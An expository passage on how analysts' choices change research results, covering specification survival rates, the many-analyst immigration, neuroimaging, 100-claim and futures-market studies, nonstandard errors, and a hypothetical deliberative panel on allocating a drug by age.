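Gao and Xiao define the survival rate as the share of specifications that have the same sign as the published result and a p-value below 0.05 under the chosen test. They do not name the papers. Papers D and F each have two sets of results.

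| Paper | Specifications | Published sign | Survival rate | Decisive choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 216 | 100% | 30% | Which covariates to include |
| B | 243 | 72% | 9% | Which observations the standard error treats as independent |
| C | 176 | 95% | 3% | Which observations the standard error treats as independent |
| D | 192 | 99% and 40% | 78% and 7% | Whether to analyse only a selected subsample |
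| E | 108 | 22% | 0% | Whether units already affected by the change can serve as a comparison group |
| F | 96 and 74 | 100% and 68% | 67% and 20% | The mathematical form of the treatment variable |
| G | 110 | 95% | 17% | How to clean the sample, and which significance test to use |
| H | 180 | 77% | 0% | Which significance test to use |
| I | 168 | 64% | 10% | Whether to adjust for trends that differed between groups |
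| J | 192 | 93% | 47% | Whether to require that no effect appears before the treatment |

The published result usually kept its direction but often lost statistical significance. In Paper C, a typical case, the treatment applied to whole areas, but the standard errors treated smaller units within an area as independent. Correcting this raised the p-value of the main result from below 0.001 to 0.150, even though the median estimate across the specifications was slightly larger than the published one. Gao and Xiao also found that the published texts rarely discussed the choices that mattered most.

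Paper J shows the limits of counting surviving specifications. Its survival rate of 47% is among the highest in the table, yet 90 of the 91 surviving specifications also show an "effect" before the treatment happened, so something other than the treatment probably produced the estimated effects.

Early screening prevents anyone from choosing options to suit a result, but the outcome still depends on who does the screening. Gao and Xiao had another company's model repeat the whole assessment, and it reached the same overall verdict on six of the ten papers. For Paper H it selected a different significance test, and the survival rate rose from 0% to 38%. For Paper I it did not include an adjustment for the differing trends, and the rate was 46% instead of 10%. The survival rates are also weak evidence about the journal as a whole, because Gao and Xiao drew only five of the papers at random.

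### Choosing the options for a panel

The twelve versions of the drug weekend are a small multiverse. An organiser could also build one from the premises of a moral argument. Either could be padded with versions that nobody would defend or that nearly duplicate each other. An adviser that gives wrong survival figures would widen the spread of verdicts, and three near-identical advisers would make their shared influence look like independent agreement. People other than the organiser should therefore rate the advisers and procedures before any panel meets. The raters should include people who think age matters and people who don't, since a single rater's standards can decide the outcome, as they did for Paper H.

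The joint test also has a counterpart, in which the organiser shuffles the adviser labels among the panels many times and sees how often chance alone produces a gap between advisers as large as the real one. Suppose the organiser runs each version with three fresh panels, 36 in all, so that each of the three advisers works with 12. If 9 of one adviser's panels put younger patients first and only 5 of another's did, shuffling the labels of those 24 panels would produce a gap at least that big about one time in five.

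## The immigration study and the variation nobody could explain

Identifying which choice changed a result is harder in a many-analyst study than in a multiverse analysis. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) recorded every decision they could identify in the work of 73 teams and tried to use those decisions to predict the teams' results. The decisions accounted for less than 5% of the variation in results.

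### One hypothesis, 1,253 estimates

The hypothesis was that immigration reduces public support for government social policies. The economists Alberto Alesina and Edward Glaeser had used a version of it to explain why social security differs between North America and Europe.

The 161 researchers, mostly sociologists and political scientists, used an international survey that asked people in 31 countries whether the government should provide things like health care, pensions and jobs. The survey ran in up to five waves between 1985 and 2016. The organisers added two measures of immigration, the stock (immigrants as a share of the population) and the flow (the net yearly change). Each team first reproduced part of a 2014 study by David Brady and Ryan Finnigan, which had mostly found no effect, then designed its own analysis and submitted a plan before running it. As in the red-card study, the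 teams had little incentive to find an effect, because everyone who finished became a co-author.

Seventy-one teams produced 1,253 estimates, with between 1 and 124 from each. When every team counts equally, about 25% of the estimates were negative and statistically significant, as the hypothesis predicts. Another 17% were positive and significant, and the remaining 58% were not significant.

Each team also stated a conclusion, and sixteen gave separate conclusions for stock and flow, which made 89 in total. Of the 89, 54 (61%) rejected the hypothesis, 23 (26%) supported it, and 12 (13%) held that these data could not test it. (The paper gives 28.5% for the 23, apparently a transposition of 25.8%.) Teams that rejected the hypothesis had usually found no clear effect, and only rarely the opposite effect. The teams could revise their conclusions after seeing everyone else's results, but none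 did.

### Predicting results from choices

Breznau and colleagues went through all the models and identified 166 decisions, such as which survey waves to use or how to combine the survey questions. For simplicity they also counted facts about the teams as decisions, including their software, experience and prior beliefs. They dropped 59 decisions that only one or two teams had made, because a regression cannot separate the effect of such a decision from that of the team that made it. They tried to predict the results from the other 107.

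The measure of success is the share of variance explained, usually written R²:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average)

In an invented example, four teams each choose a measure of immigration and a set of countries. Their estimates are in hundredths of a standard deviation.

| Team | Measure | Countries | Estimate | Prediction from the measure alone |
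|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Stock | All | 3 | 1 |
| B | Stock | Western Europe | −1 | 1 |
| C | Flow | All | −3 | −1 |
| D | Flow | Western Europe | 1 | −1 |

The average estimate is 0, so the squared distances from it are 9, 1, 9 and 1, which add up to 20. If we know only which measure a team used, the best prediction of its estimate is the average for teams that used that measure, which is 1 for stock and −1 for flow. Each prediction misses by 2, so the squared errors add up to 16. The choice of measure therefore explains 1 − 16/20 = 20% of the variance, leaving 80% unexplained.

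In the immigration study, decisions about research design explained 2.6% of the variance in the estimates, and the researchers' characteristics explained at most 1.2%. Breznau and colleagues had expected expertise or prior beliefs to matter, but neither was significantly associated with the results. They attribute the 95.2% of the variance that remained unexplained to idiosyncratic decisions, many so small that researchers don't notice making them.

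### What the remainder may contain

Unexplained variance need not be random. In the invented case, the set of countries explains nothing by itself, because the average estimate is 0 for both all countries and Western Europe. But switching from all countries to Western Europe lowers the estimate by 4 for teams that use stock and raises it by 4 for teams that use flow. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one choice depends on another. A regression that treats each choice separately misses the interaction and leaves 80% of the variance unexplained, even though the two choices fully determine every estimate.

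There is good evidence that interactions between choices matter a great deal in the immigration data. Breznau and colleagues also ran a multiverse of 2,304 models by computer, in which the listed decisions explained only about 16% of the variance. Most of the other 84% probably came from combinations of choices, because a computer running a fixed set of options doesn't add human inconsistency or error. In 2025 Saltelli, Lachi and colleagues, including Breznau, proposed splitting the variance into the part due to single choices and the part due to their combinations, in *Global Sensitivity Analysis Unveils the Hidden Universe of Uncertainty in Multiverse Studies*. According to Rewolinski, Simson and colleagues (2026), in *Pinpointing Pivot Points*, this reanalysis found that interactions produced most of the variation.

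Rewolinski and colleagues prefer a method without regression, which compares analyses that are identical except for one choice and averages the sizes of the differences. In the invented case, changing the countries moves the estimate by 4 with either measure. Changing the measure moves it by 6 with all countries and by 2 with Western Europe, which also averages 4. The two choices matter equally by this method, although the regression attributed 20% of the variance to the measure and none to the countries. But the method needs pairs of analyses that differ in only one choice, and teams that choose freely rarely produce them.

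There were also too few teams to estimate the interactions between decisions. Adding the combination of measure and countries to the regression in the invented example would explain 100% of the variance, but only because a regression with four adjustable numbers can fit any four estimates. Breznau and colleagues had 107 decisions and only 87 cases at the team level. The decisions formed 2,637 usable pairs, and the organisers judged that a regression could include at most seven. They ran about a million regressions on random sets of seven pairs, but explained no more of the variance than before.

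Mistakes also explain some of the remaining variation. The organisers could not reproduce some teams' results because the code contained errors or did not match the model the team had intended. Those teams corrected their work, and some changed their conclusions. This check would have missed an error that gives the same wrong number every time.

### Choices missing from the list

The organisers could only use choices that they had recorded. Balaji and colleagues measured how much such a list can miss by running ForkSCOPE, their system for charting forks from code, on 204 AI agents' analyses of the football data and the scripts of 19 of the original human teams. It found 317 forks. Earlier researchers had sorted the same agents' decisions using a list fixed in advance. ForkSCOPE recovered at least 91% of the decision points on that list, but the list had no counterpart for 60% of the decision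 points that analysts reached most often, including several reached in more than half of the analyses. One missing item was trying out models that never appeared in the final script, the kind of choice Gelman and Loken worried about.

Written reports are an even poorer record. From the reports alone, Balaji and colleagues could recover about 64% of the AI agents' decisions and 53% of the human teams'. They estimate that 7 to 9% of the decisions appear in the code but not in the text, though this rate roughly doubled when another language model did the reading. The number of forks is also uncertain. Repeated runs on the same input found between about 281 and 317, and most of the variation was in forks that few analyses reached.

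A better list of forks explains more of the variation, but not all of it. With 36 forks, Balaji and colleagues explained 49% of the variance in whether an AI agent declared the red-card hypothesis supported. The figure fell to 29% for agents left out of the regression, and it was only 8% for the size of the estimate. The choice of how to calculate standard errors mattered most for the verdict. The agents made these choices themselves, so the percentages describe associations and do not show what would happen if someone changed one choice and held the others fixed.

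### Whether there was much to explain

Two letters to the journal questioned the size of the variation. In *Variation across analysts in statistical significance, yet consistently small effect sizes*, Mathur, Covington and VanderWeele (2023) pointed out that 90% of the estimates lay between −0.037 and 0.037 standard deviations, while the conventional benchmark for a small effect is 0.2. The survey had tens of thousands of respondents, so even a tiny estimate could be statistically significant. On this view, most teams found the same negligible effect but differed in whether their estimates were statistically significant.

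Mathur and colleagues added that much of the unexplained variation might be sampling error, which ordinary confidence intervals already cover. Removing it by meta-analysis, a method for combining separate estimates, narrowed the range to ±0.014. This step probably removes too much, because two teams that run the same model on the same respondents get the same estimate, however large the sampling error. Sampling error can only make estimates differ between teams that used different countries, years or questions. Mathur and colleagues' point about effect sizes holds without this step, and Breznau, Rinke and Wuttke (2023) accepted in *Reply to Mathur et al* that they should have paid more attention to effect sizes.

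In *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight* (2023), the sociologist Per Engzell argued that the teams had tested several hypotheses. He wrote that with six survey questions about different policies and at least two measures of immigration, it would be remarkable if the results did not vary. He also observed that much of the variation was among estimates from the same team. Brady and Finnigan's original paper had reported 174 estimates with a similarly broad spread, so readers could already see such variation in one ordinary paper. The variation within teams also kept the immigration study out of a 2024 review of many-analyst studies, *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates*, because nobody could say which of a team's estimates should represent it.

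Engzell's observation changes the meaning of the headline figure. In *Reply to Engzell*, Breznau and Rinke (2023) put the differences between teams at 11.2% of the total variance, so the 95.2% mostly concerns why estimates from the same team differ. The relevant figure for why teams differ is the 82.4% of the variance between teams that stayed unexplained, which is only about 9% of the total variance. Breznau and Rinke reply that differences between teams still matter, because each team draws one conclusion and a published paper would report that conclusion. Their data support this, since the teams did split into supporters, rejecters and doubters. But the study is much better evidence that researchers reach different conclusions than that they find very different effects.

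### The analysts' politics

Breznau later reanalysed the same data with the economist George Borjas and reached a different answer about prior beliefs. Before the teams began, the organisers had asked each researcher whether immigration laws in their country should be tougher or more relaxed, on a scale from 0 to 6. In *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (*Science Advances*, 2026), Borjas and Breznau used the answers to classify the 71 teams. They counted 31 teams as pro-immigration because more than half of the members chose 5 or 6, nine as anti-immigration because at least one member chose 1 or 2, and the other 31 as moderate.

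Each estimate is the change in the probability of supporting social programmes when the immigrant share of the population rises by one percentage point. The average was 0.014 for pro-immigration teams and −0.019 for anti-immigration teams, a small gap of 0.033. Adjusting for the teams' academic disciplines, size, skill and experience widened the gap to 0.085 (standard error 0.031), about two thirds of the distance between the 10th and 90th percentiles of all the estimates.

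Borjas and Breznau traced most of the gap to five choices:

- whether to merge the survey questions into one scale
- whether to measure immigration as a stock or a flow
- whether to use a model that allows for differences between countries and years
- whether to include all the countries
- whether to include the 2016 wave

Teams used 58 combinations of these. Borjas and Breznau averaged the estimates from the models that used each combination. When they replaced each team's estimates with these averages, a gap of 0.058 remained, so they concluded that the five choices accounted for 0.058/0.085, or 68%, of the difference. This figure is probably too high, because only anti-immigration teams used the combinations with the lowest averages, and those averages therefore partly repeat the teams' own results.

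They argue that the 2022 paper missed the pattern because its regression included both the teams' beliefs and their design choices. If beliefs affect results through the choice of design, design is a mediator, and adjusting for it hides the effect. They cannot say whether researchers knowingly favoured models that suited their beliefs.

Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), who had reanalysed the red-card study, disputed all this within months in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*. They reproduced the numbers but argued that these depend on a coding error. The regression gives each mix of disciplines its own baseline, so a team that is the only one with its mix has no influence on the estimated effect of ideology. Four teams were in this position, and their 80 estimates contradicted the ideology hypothesis. When Auspurg and Brüderl changed the coding so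 that these teams counted, the effect was no longer significant. It also disappeared when they kept the original coding of disciplines but used the 2022 paper's version of the outcome and its weights.

In *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026), Borjas and Breznau called the claim of a coding error false and stood by their conclusions. Both sides had run a specification curve. Borjas and Breznau estimated 883 models and found an effect of ideology in 88% of them at a lenient threshold of p < 0.10. Auspurg and Brüderl estimated 84 and found a significant positive effect in three, according to *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a blog post that quotes their comment. The two sides evidently disagreed about which modeling choices are reasonable.

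An effect that depends on how four teams are classified is weak evidence, whether or not "error" is the right word. It is weaker still because the gap was small before adjustment and adjusting for discipline produced most of the effect. But nine anti-immigration teams are too few to show that ideology had no influence. The researchers may also have hidden unpopular views, since they knew the organisers would see their answers.

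### Reading the minutes of a panel

The minutes of the drug panel would list the adviser, the order of the topics, the voting rule and the reasons residents gave. If several panels reached different verdicts, an organiser might not find the cause in the minutes, even if they were accurate. Nobody would write down that one resident's story about her father changed the mood before lunch, or that the adviser never mentioned disability.

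The recorded choices can also mislead when they interact. Suppose starting with years of life favours younger patients when the adviser presents figures, but older ones when the adviser describes individual patients. On average across both advisers, the order of topics would seem not to matter, even though it decided many of the verdicts.

An organiser can estimate how much of the variation in verdicts the recorded choices leave unexplained by running several panels with the same adviser, agenda and voting rule. Breznau and colleagues had no such repeats, since no two of their 1,261 models were identical. The 36-panel design would run three panels for each version of the weekend. If the three often disagree, something outside the recorded choices is affecting the verdict, perhaps the residents themselves or the course of the conversation. With so few panels, the estimate would be rough.

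Residents' prior views raise the problem that Borjas and Breznau describe. Panels that choose their own agenda may choose one that suits what most members already think. An organiser who then adjusts for the agenda could wrongly conclude that prior views made no difference. Assigning agendas at random avoids this, but it removes one way people with strong views influence a real deliberation.

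## When results and verdicts disagree

The immigration teams found mostly negligible effects, yet some supported the hypothesis, some rejected it and others were doubtful. An analyst has to decide how strong a result must be to support the hypothesis, so two analysts with similar results can reach different verdicts. Two large projects, one in neuroscience and one across the social sciences, recorded analysts' conclusions as well as their results.

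### Seventy teams and nine questions

Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020), in *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, gave 70 teams the same brain scans of 108 people. While being scanned, these people accepted or rejected gambles with an even chance of winning one sum or losing another. For one group of 54, the range of possible losses was half that of possible gains, and for the other group the two ranges were the same. The scans used functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity in many thousands of small cubes of brain called voxels.

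The organisers fixed nine hypotheses in advance. Eight predicted that activity in a named region would rise or fall with the size of the possible gain or loss in one group, and the ninth compared the two groups. Teams had up to 100 days to analyse the data using their laboratories' usual methods and answer yes or no to each hypothesis by their own criteria. All but one of the teams had published this kind of research before, and no two analysed the data in the same way.

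| Hypothesis | Teams that said yes | Analysts' forecast | Outsiders' forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Gains, frontal region, smaller losses | 37% | 81% | 73% |
| 2. Gains, frontal region, equal scale | 21% | 75% | 73% |
| 3. Gains, striatum, smaller losses | 23% | 74% | 88% |
| 4. Gains, striatum, equal scale | 33% | 79% | 88% |
| 5. Losses, frontal region, smaller losses | 84% | 95% | 69% |
| 6. Losses, frontal region, equal scale | 33% | 81% | 69% |
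| 7. Losses, amygdala, smaller losses | 6% | 7% | 56% |
| 8. Losses, amygdala, equal scale | 6% | 27% | 58% |
| 9. Losses, amygdala, difference between groups | 6% | 19% | 48% |

On average, 20% of the teams disagreed with the majority on a hypothesis, where the maximum possible is 50%. Nearly all teams rejected the three amygdala hypotheses and most accepted the fifth hypothesis, but on the other five the minority averaged 29%. Teams were more confident on the hypotheses where they agreed more, so their confidence was somewhat informative.

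### Similar maps, different answers

Before answering, each team computed a statistical map, which gives every voxel a number showing how closely its activity followed the gains or losses. The team then set a cut-off, discarded the voxels below it, and checked whether any remaining voxels lay in the predicted region. The organisers collected each team's map both with and without the cut-off.

They compared the first set by rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps put the voxels in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Depending on the hypothesis, the average correlation was between 0.18 and 0.52 across all pairs of teams, and between 0.44 and 0.85 within the largest cluster of similar maps. After the teams applied their cut-offs, the maps barely overlapped. Of the voxels that at least one team in a pair had marked as active, both teams had typically marked between 0 and 6%.

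For the first hypothesis, the largest cluster contained 50 teams, and Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.67 within it. Yet 38% of those teams said yes and 62% said no. To see how this can happen, suppose the strongest voxel in the region scores 3.4 for one team and 2.9 for another, and both use a cut-off of 3.1. The first team says yes and the second says no, although their maps may have the same shape.

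The answers still varied about as much when the organisers applied one cut-off and one definition of each region to every team's map, so different cut-offs were not the whole explanation. Two closely correlated maps can differ a great deal in strength, because a correlation ignores overall scale. The choice of common rule also changed which hypothesis had more support. Under a simple fixed cut-off, 73% of the maps supported hypothesis 1 and 39% supported hypothesis 2. Under a rule that limits the expected share of false positives, 59% supported hypothesis 1 and 77% supported hypothesis 2.

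Some of the disagreement came from mistakes. For hypotheses 1 and 3, seven teams had maps that ran opposite to those in the main cluster, and at least four of these teams had used a model that did not separate the response to gains from the response to doing the task.

The organisers also pooled the teams' maps, accounting for their shared scans. The pooled map supported hypotheses 2, 4, 5 and 6, but most teams had rejected three of those four, so combining the results gave the opposite answer to a vote among verdicts on those three. The pooled support was thin for hypothesis 2, where it rested on 7 of the region's 3,402 voxels, and for hypothesis 4, where it rested on 7 of 173. Methods for pooling are still developing. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes*, which reuses the maps of 55 of the teams, notes that such work assumes every analysis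 is correct. The seven reversed maps make that assumption doubtful here. Nobody knows which of the nine hypotheses are true, so the study cannot show whether the majority or the pooled map was right.

### What researchers expected

About six weeks after the teams had submitted their answers, and before anyone outside the organising group knew the totals, the organisers opened two prediction markets, one for 83 members of the analysis teams and one for 65 researchers who had not analysed the data. Each trader received tokens worth $50 and could buy or sell shares in each hypothesis. A share paid out according to the fraction of teams that had said yes, so its price was a forecast of that fraction.

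Traders in both markets greatly overestimated how many teams would find an effect. The average forecast was 60% among the analysts and 69% among the outsiders, while the true average was 28%. The analysts still ranked the hypotheses in almost the right order (a correlation of 0.96), probably because they knew their own team's results and mostly traded in line with them. Traders who rated themselves as more expert earned no more than the others. With only nine hypotheses per market, these measurements are rough, but the overestimate appeared in both markets.

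### One claim from each of 100 studies

Organisers of many-analyst studies may choose questions they expect people to disagree about, so the famous cases could show more disagreement than is typical. Aczel and colleagues tried to measure how much analysts ordinarily disagree. They drew 100 studies from a stratified random sample of papers published in 62 journals between 2009 and 2018, took one claim from each, and collected 504 reanalyses from 457 analysts.

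Each analyst had two tasks. In the first, they could run any analyses they liked but had to draw a single conclusion about the claim. In the second, they had to produce one statistical result to compare with a particular result in the paper, sometimes with instructions about which data to use. The verdicts come from the first task and the effect sizes from the second.

To compare effect sizes, the organisers converted them to Cohen's d, which expresses differences in standard deviations (0.2 for the tutoring gain of 3 points). Aczel and colleagues had decided in advance to count two results as the same if they differed by no more than 0.05. For the tutoring study, any estimate from 2.25 to 3.75 points would count. They also tried a window of 0.20, which is strict for a large effect but very loose for a small one. In the tutoring study, it would accept anything from no gain to 6 points.

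Of the 396 effect sizes that could be converted and compared, 34% were within 0.05 of the original and 57% were within 0.20. The reanalyses also tended to give smaller effects, with a median of 0.35 against 0.43 in the original papers. The original researchers may have favoured larger estimates, or the reanalysts smaller ones.

The verdicts matched the paper's much more often than the effect sizes did. Of the 504 reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or an inconclusive result, and 2% found the opposite effect. The gap is striking because the second task was more constrained than the first, which should have brought the effect sizes closer together.

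Experiments held up better than observational studies, with all the analysts confirming the claim in 47% of experiments but only 27% of observational studies. Analysts' self-rated statistical expertise made no visible difference, but most rated themselves highly, so a difference would be hard to detect. Expertise may matter more elsewhere, since a brain-imaging project using a different technique titled its paper *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience*.

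### When a claim counts as robust

Aczel and colleagues also counted how many of the 100 claims were robust, and the answer depends on the rule.

| Share of analysts who must confirm the claim | Claims that pass |
|---|---|
| All of them | 34 |
| More than 80% | 39 |
| More than half | 80 |

(The 34 claims here have nothing to do with the 34% of effect sizes above. The figures happen to coincide.)

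The first two rules give almost the same count because most claims had exactly five analysts. Four out of five is exactly 80%, not more, so a claim with five analysts and one dissenter fails both rules. Changing "more than" to "at least" would let all such claims pass.

Unanimity also becomes less likely as analysts are added. Suppose nine in ten competent analysts would confirm a certain claim. Five analysts chosen at random will all confirm it 59% of the time (0.9⁵), but twenty will do so only 12% of the time (0.9²⁰), even though the claim is equally sound in both cases. If a claim counts as robust only when every analyst confirms it, the share of robust claims therefore means little without the number of analysts.

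Disagreement was concentrated in some of the claims. If every analyst had had the same 74% chance of confirming every claim, all five analysts would have confirmed about 22 claims in 100, and a majority would have confirmed about 89. The actual figures were 34 and 80, so more claims than expected had unanimous support, and more lacked majority support. One famous case could come from either group, so it may overstate or understate the usual disagreement. *One data set, many analysts* attributes part of the variation in such studies to three avoidable pitfalls, which would make the studies overstate disagreement.

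The project has limits besides the small number of analysts per claim. Aczel and colleagues accepted the risk of anchoring analysts on the original paper because many papers mix theory with method, and they feared that hiding the method would hide part of the theory. They also excluded studies whose data they could not obtain or whose results failed an attempted reproduction, as well as claims too ambiguous to match with a single test. These exclusions probably made agreement more likely.

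The filter for reproducible data may matter a good deal. Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio (2026), in *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science*, describe a project in which teams tried to reproduce 64 recent articles from one psychology journal. Teams could fully reproduce 58% of the articles when they started from the authors' final data set, but only 28% when they started from the raw data, so much ordinary research would fail a strict version of the filter. All the claims in the sample were originally reported as statistically significant, so the project doesn't show how often other analysts would find an effect where a paper had reported none.

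Anyone who picks the rule after seeing the results can describe the same 100 claims as mostly robust or mostly fragile. This is the same problem Gelman and Loken identify in data-dependent choices of analysis. Researchers who claim that a conclusion "survives" reanalysis should therefore report the number of analysts, how they were chosen, and a threshold fixed in advance. Aczel and colleagues warn against blanket rules because the precision a reader needs depends on the purpose. So the threshold should suit the purpose, but it can still be set beforehand.

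A threshold fixed in advance can still be a poor one. Researchers in the larger project that supplied the 100 studies also tested 274 published effects again with new data, and used thirteen methods to judge whether each replication had succeeded. López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, tested those methods on simulated studies and found that they could not reliably determine success at typical sample sizes. Researchers can avoid a threshold by reporting the spread of the estimates, as finance researchers do with nonstandard errors, which measure how much estimates vary across researchers who use the same data.

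### Distance between panels

A vote on the drug rule gives a yes-or-no verdict, with a cut-off at seven votes out of twelve. A panel that votes seven to five for younger patients and one that votes seven to five against them will appear on opposite sides of a report, though the first has only two more votes in favor. A panel that votes twelve to none for younger patients will appear on the same side as the first.

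The organiser can also ask for a graded answer, which is closer to the brain map than a vote is. Suppose a younger patient typically gains ten more years of life from the drug than an older one. Before the vote, each resident writes down the smallest difference in years that would justify putting the younger patient first. If the middle answer is nine years in one panel, eleven in a second and two in a third, the first and third panels will probably vote yes and the second no. But the first panel's answer is much closer to the second's than to the third's. If the difference in expected benefit changed slightly, either of the first two panels might change its verdict, but the third would not.

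Some residents will object that their view has no such number, for instance because they think age should never count. Requiring one would misrepresent their view, so the form should let them say they have none, and the organiser should count those answers separately.

An organiser who plans to claim that a verdict survived a rerun should also announce beforehand how many panels must agree. Requiring unanimity would be too strict for the 36-panel design, because even if every panel had a 90% chance of putting younger patients first, all 36 would do so only about 2% of the time. The threshold also shouldn't depend on how obvious the verdict feels to the people who reached it. The brain-scan analysts forecast more than twice as many positive answers as there were, even though they had worked on the data themselves.

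## The futures-market study and nonstandard errors

Reporting a spread of estimates removes the need for a threshold, but someone still has to decide how to measure the spread. *Nonstandard Errors* (Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) proposed a measure and tested it on 164 teams that analysed the same financial data.

### Six trends in 720 million trades

Deutsche Börse, the German exchange operator, supplied 720 million records of trades in EuroStoxx 50 futures from 2002 to 2018. The value of these contracts follows the share prices of large companies in the euro area. Each record showed whether an exchange member had traded for a client or on its own account.

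The organisers wrote six hypotheses, each stating that some feature of the market had not changed over time:

- market efficiency, meaning how closely prices follow a random walk, in which past changes do not help to predict the next one
- the realised spread, the part of the gap between buying and selling prices that the trader who offered the price keeps as gross profit
- clients' share of total trading volume
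- the realised spread on clients' orders
- the share of client trading done through market orders, which execute at once at the best price available
- clients' gross trading revenue, which is what clients as a group gain or lose on a day's trades, relative to the amount they trade

For each hypothesis, every team chose its own measure, estimated the average yearly change in percent, and reported a standard error. Teams had one or two members. About half included an associate or full professor, and 31% had published in a leading finance or economics journal. A separate group of 34 peer evaluators, most of them more senior, rated the teams' work. The organisers promised co-authorship to everyone who finished, so teams had no need to search for significant results. Of the 168 teams that started, 164 finished.

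The project had four stages in 2021:

1. From January to March, teams received the instructions and the data. They worked in secret and submitted a short paper with their code.
2. In May, each team received comments from two anonymous evaluators and could revise its analysis.
3. In June, every team received the five papers that the evaluators had rated highest, without their authors' names, and could revise again.
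4. At the end of June, teams received nothing new but submitted final estimates without having to supply code. A team could therefore adopt the result of a method that it admired but could not program.

### The model and the measure

Menkveld and colleagues write the estimate of team j as

X_j = e_j + ε_j

Here e_j is the value that the team's method would give on average over many fresh samples, and ε_j is the sampling error, the part due to the particular sample. The standard error describes the typical size of ε_j. The nonstandard error describes differences between teams:

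NSE = Q₀.₇₅(X) − Q₀.₂₅(X)

Q₀.₇₅ and Q₀.₂₅ are the 75th and 25th percentiles of the teams' estimates, so the nonstandard error is their interquartile range. With many teams and large data sets, the sampling errors shrink towards zero and the measure approaches the interquartile range of the e_j alone. Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Standard Errors*, an early version of the paper, point out that larger data sets reduce standard errors but not nonstandard ones. As data sets grow, differences between researchers will make up more of the total uncertainty.

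The organisers use "error" to mean erratic, not mistaken, because they think no analysis path is right in an absolute sense. They compare researchers with judges, some of whom give harsher sentences than others.

A single extreme estimate can dominate the standard deviation, a more familiar measure of spread than the interquartile range. Suppose five teams estimate yearly changes of −4, −2, −1, 0 and 2%. The standard deviation is 2.2 and the interquartile range, from −2 to 0, is 2. If the last team reports 1,000% instead of 2%, the standard deviation rises to 448, but the interquartile range is still 2.

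In the real data, one team reported that market efficiency had risen by 74,491% a year, which raised the average of all 164 estimates to 446% and their standard deviation to 5,818%. Another team reported that the spread clients paid had fallen by 6,275,383% a year. The standard deviation for that measure was 490,024% with that estimate and 245% without it.

The interquartile range would be the same even if the 41 teams at each end of the distribution had reported more extreme results. Menkveld and colleagues therefore also report the interdecile range, the distance between the 10th and 90th percentiles.

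### How far apart the teams were

The table shows the estimates in percent a year and the ranges in percentage points.

| Feature of the market | Median, stage 1 | Nonstandard error, stage 1 | Range implied by the median standard error | Nonstandard error, stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | −1.1 | 6.7 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| Realised spread | 0.0 | 7.5 | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| Clients' share of volume | −3.3 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
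| Realised spread on client orders | 0.1 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 2.4 |
| Share of market orders | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Clients' trading revenue | 0.0 | 21.4 | 13.1 | 1.1 |

The median team found that market efficiency had fallen by 1.1% a year. The middle half of the estimates ran from −6.2% to 0.5%, which gives a nonstandard error of 6.7 points and leaves the direction of the change in doubt. The middle half of a normal distribution spans 1.35 standard deviations, so Menkveld and colleagues multiplied the median standard error of 2.5 points by 1.35 to find the range that sampling error alone would produce. This came to about 3.4 points, about half the observed range, so a reader who saw only one team's standard error would have missed the larger source of uncertainty.

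By the same calculation for the other hypotheses, differences between teams were larger than sampling error for clients' revenue, about equal to it for the two realised spreads, and smaller for the two shares. The organisers' summary that the two kinds of variation are "similar in magnitude" is fair overall, but the ratio for market efficiency is one of the highest.

Menkveld and colleagues also tested whether each team's estimate differed significantly from the median, using a strict threshold to allow for the 164 tests. Depending on the hypothesis, between 11 and 38 teams' estimates did. The highest count was for clients' share of volume, where the estimates were close together but many teams reported very small standard errors. The organisers say some of those standard errors may be too small, in which case the test found too many differences.

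The teams expected much less disagreement than there was. Each predicted the standard deviation of all the teams' estimates, and the organisers offered $300 to a random fifth of the teams for a prediction within 50% of the true figure. On average the predictions were 71.7% too low. Outliers inflate this number, and the organisers concede that they should also have asked about the interquartile range. But even after they dropped the top and bottom 2.5% of estimates, at least three quarters of the teams had guessed too low on every hypothesis except the one about clients' share of volume.

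### The forks behind the spread

After the experiment, the organisers sent every team a questionnaire about its choices at six to nine forks per hypothesis. *Non-Standard Errors* (Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues, 2023, accepted manuscript) describes the multiverse analysis that the organisers built from the answers. The forks for clients' revenue alone allow 6,912 combinations. The organisers ran only the paths that at least one team had taken, and gave more weight to paths that several teams had taken. For each fork, they measured how much the distribution of estimates differed between the options.

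The statistical model and the frequency of the data mattered most across the hypotheses. About 60% of teams averaged period-to-period percentage changes, and many of them used daily data. Suppose a measure of inefficiency rises from 1 to 2 on one day and returns to 1 on the next. The two changes are +100% and −50%, which average +25% a day, although the measure is back where it began. Over a year of 250 trading days, that adds up to 6,250%. Using logarithms avoids the problem, because the logarithms of 2 and ½ add up to zero.

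In the multiverse, averaging percentage changes in market efficiency gave a median trend of −23,000% a year with daily data, −200% with monthly data and −4.56% with yearly data. Fitting a straight line or using logarithms gave no such gap between data frequencies. Menkveld and colleagues attribute the gap to Jensen's inequality, a theorem about the averages of curved functions. But their formula assumes that successive changes are independent, in which case its two sides are equal, so swings like the one in the example are a more likely cause.

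Estimates of the change in market efficiency also depended on the time scale. If prices follow a random walk, the variance of price changes grows in proportion to time, so one-minute changes should have 60 times the variance of one-second changes. Most teams measured how far the data departed from this proportion, but they compared different intervals. Nearly all the analyses that compared seconds with minutes showed a fall in efficiency. Among those that compared days with months, about half showed a fall and half a rise. The two groups arguably estimated different things, since a market can become less efficient from second to second without becoming less efficient from month to month.

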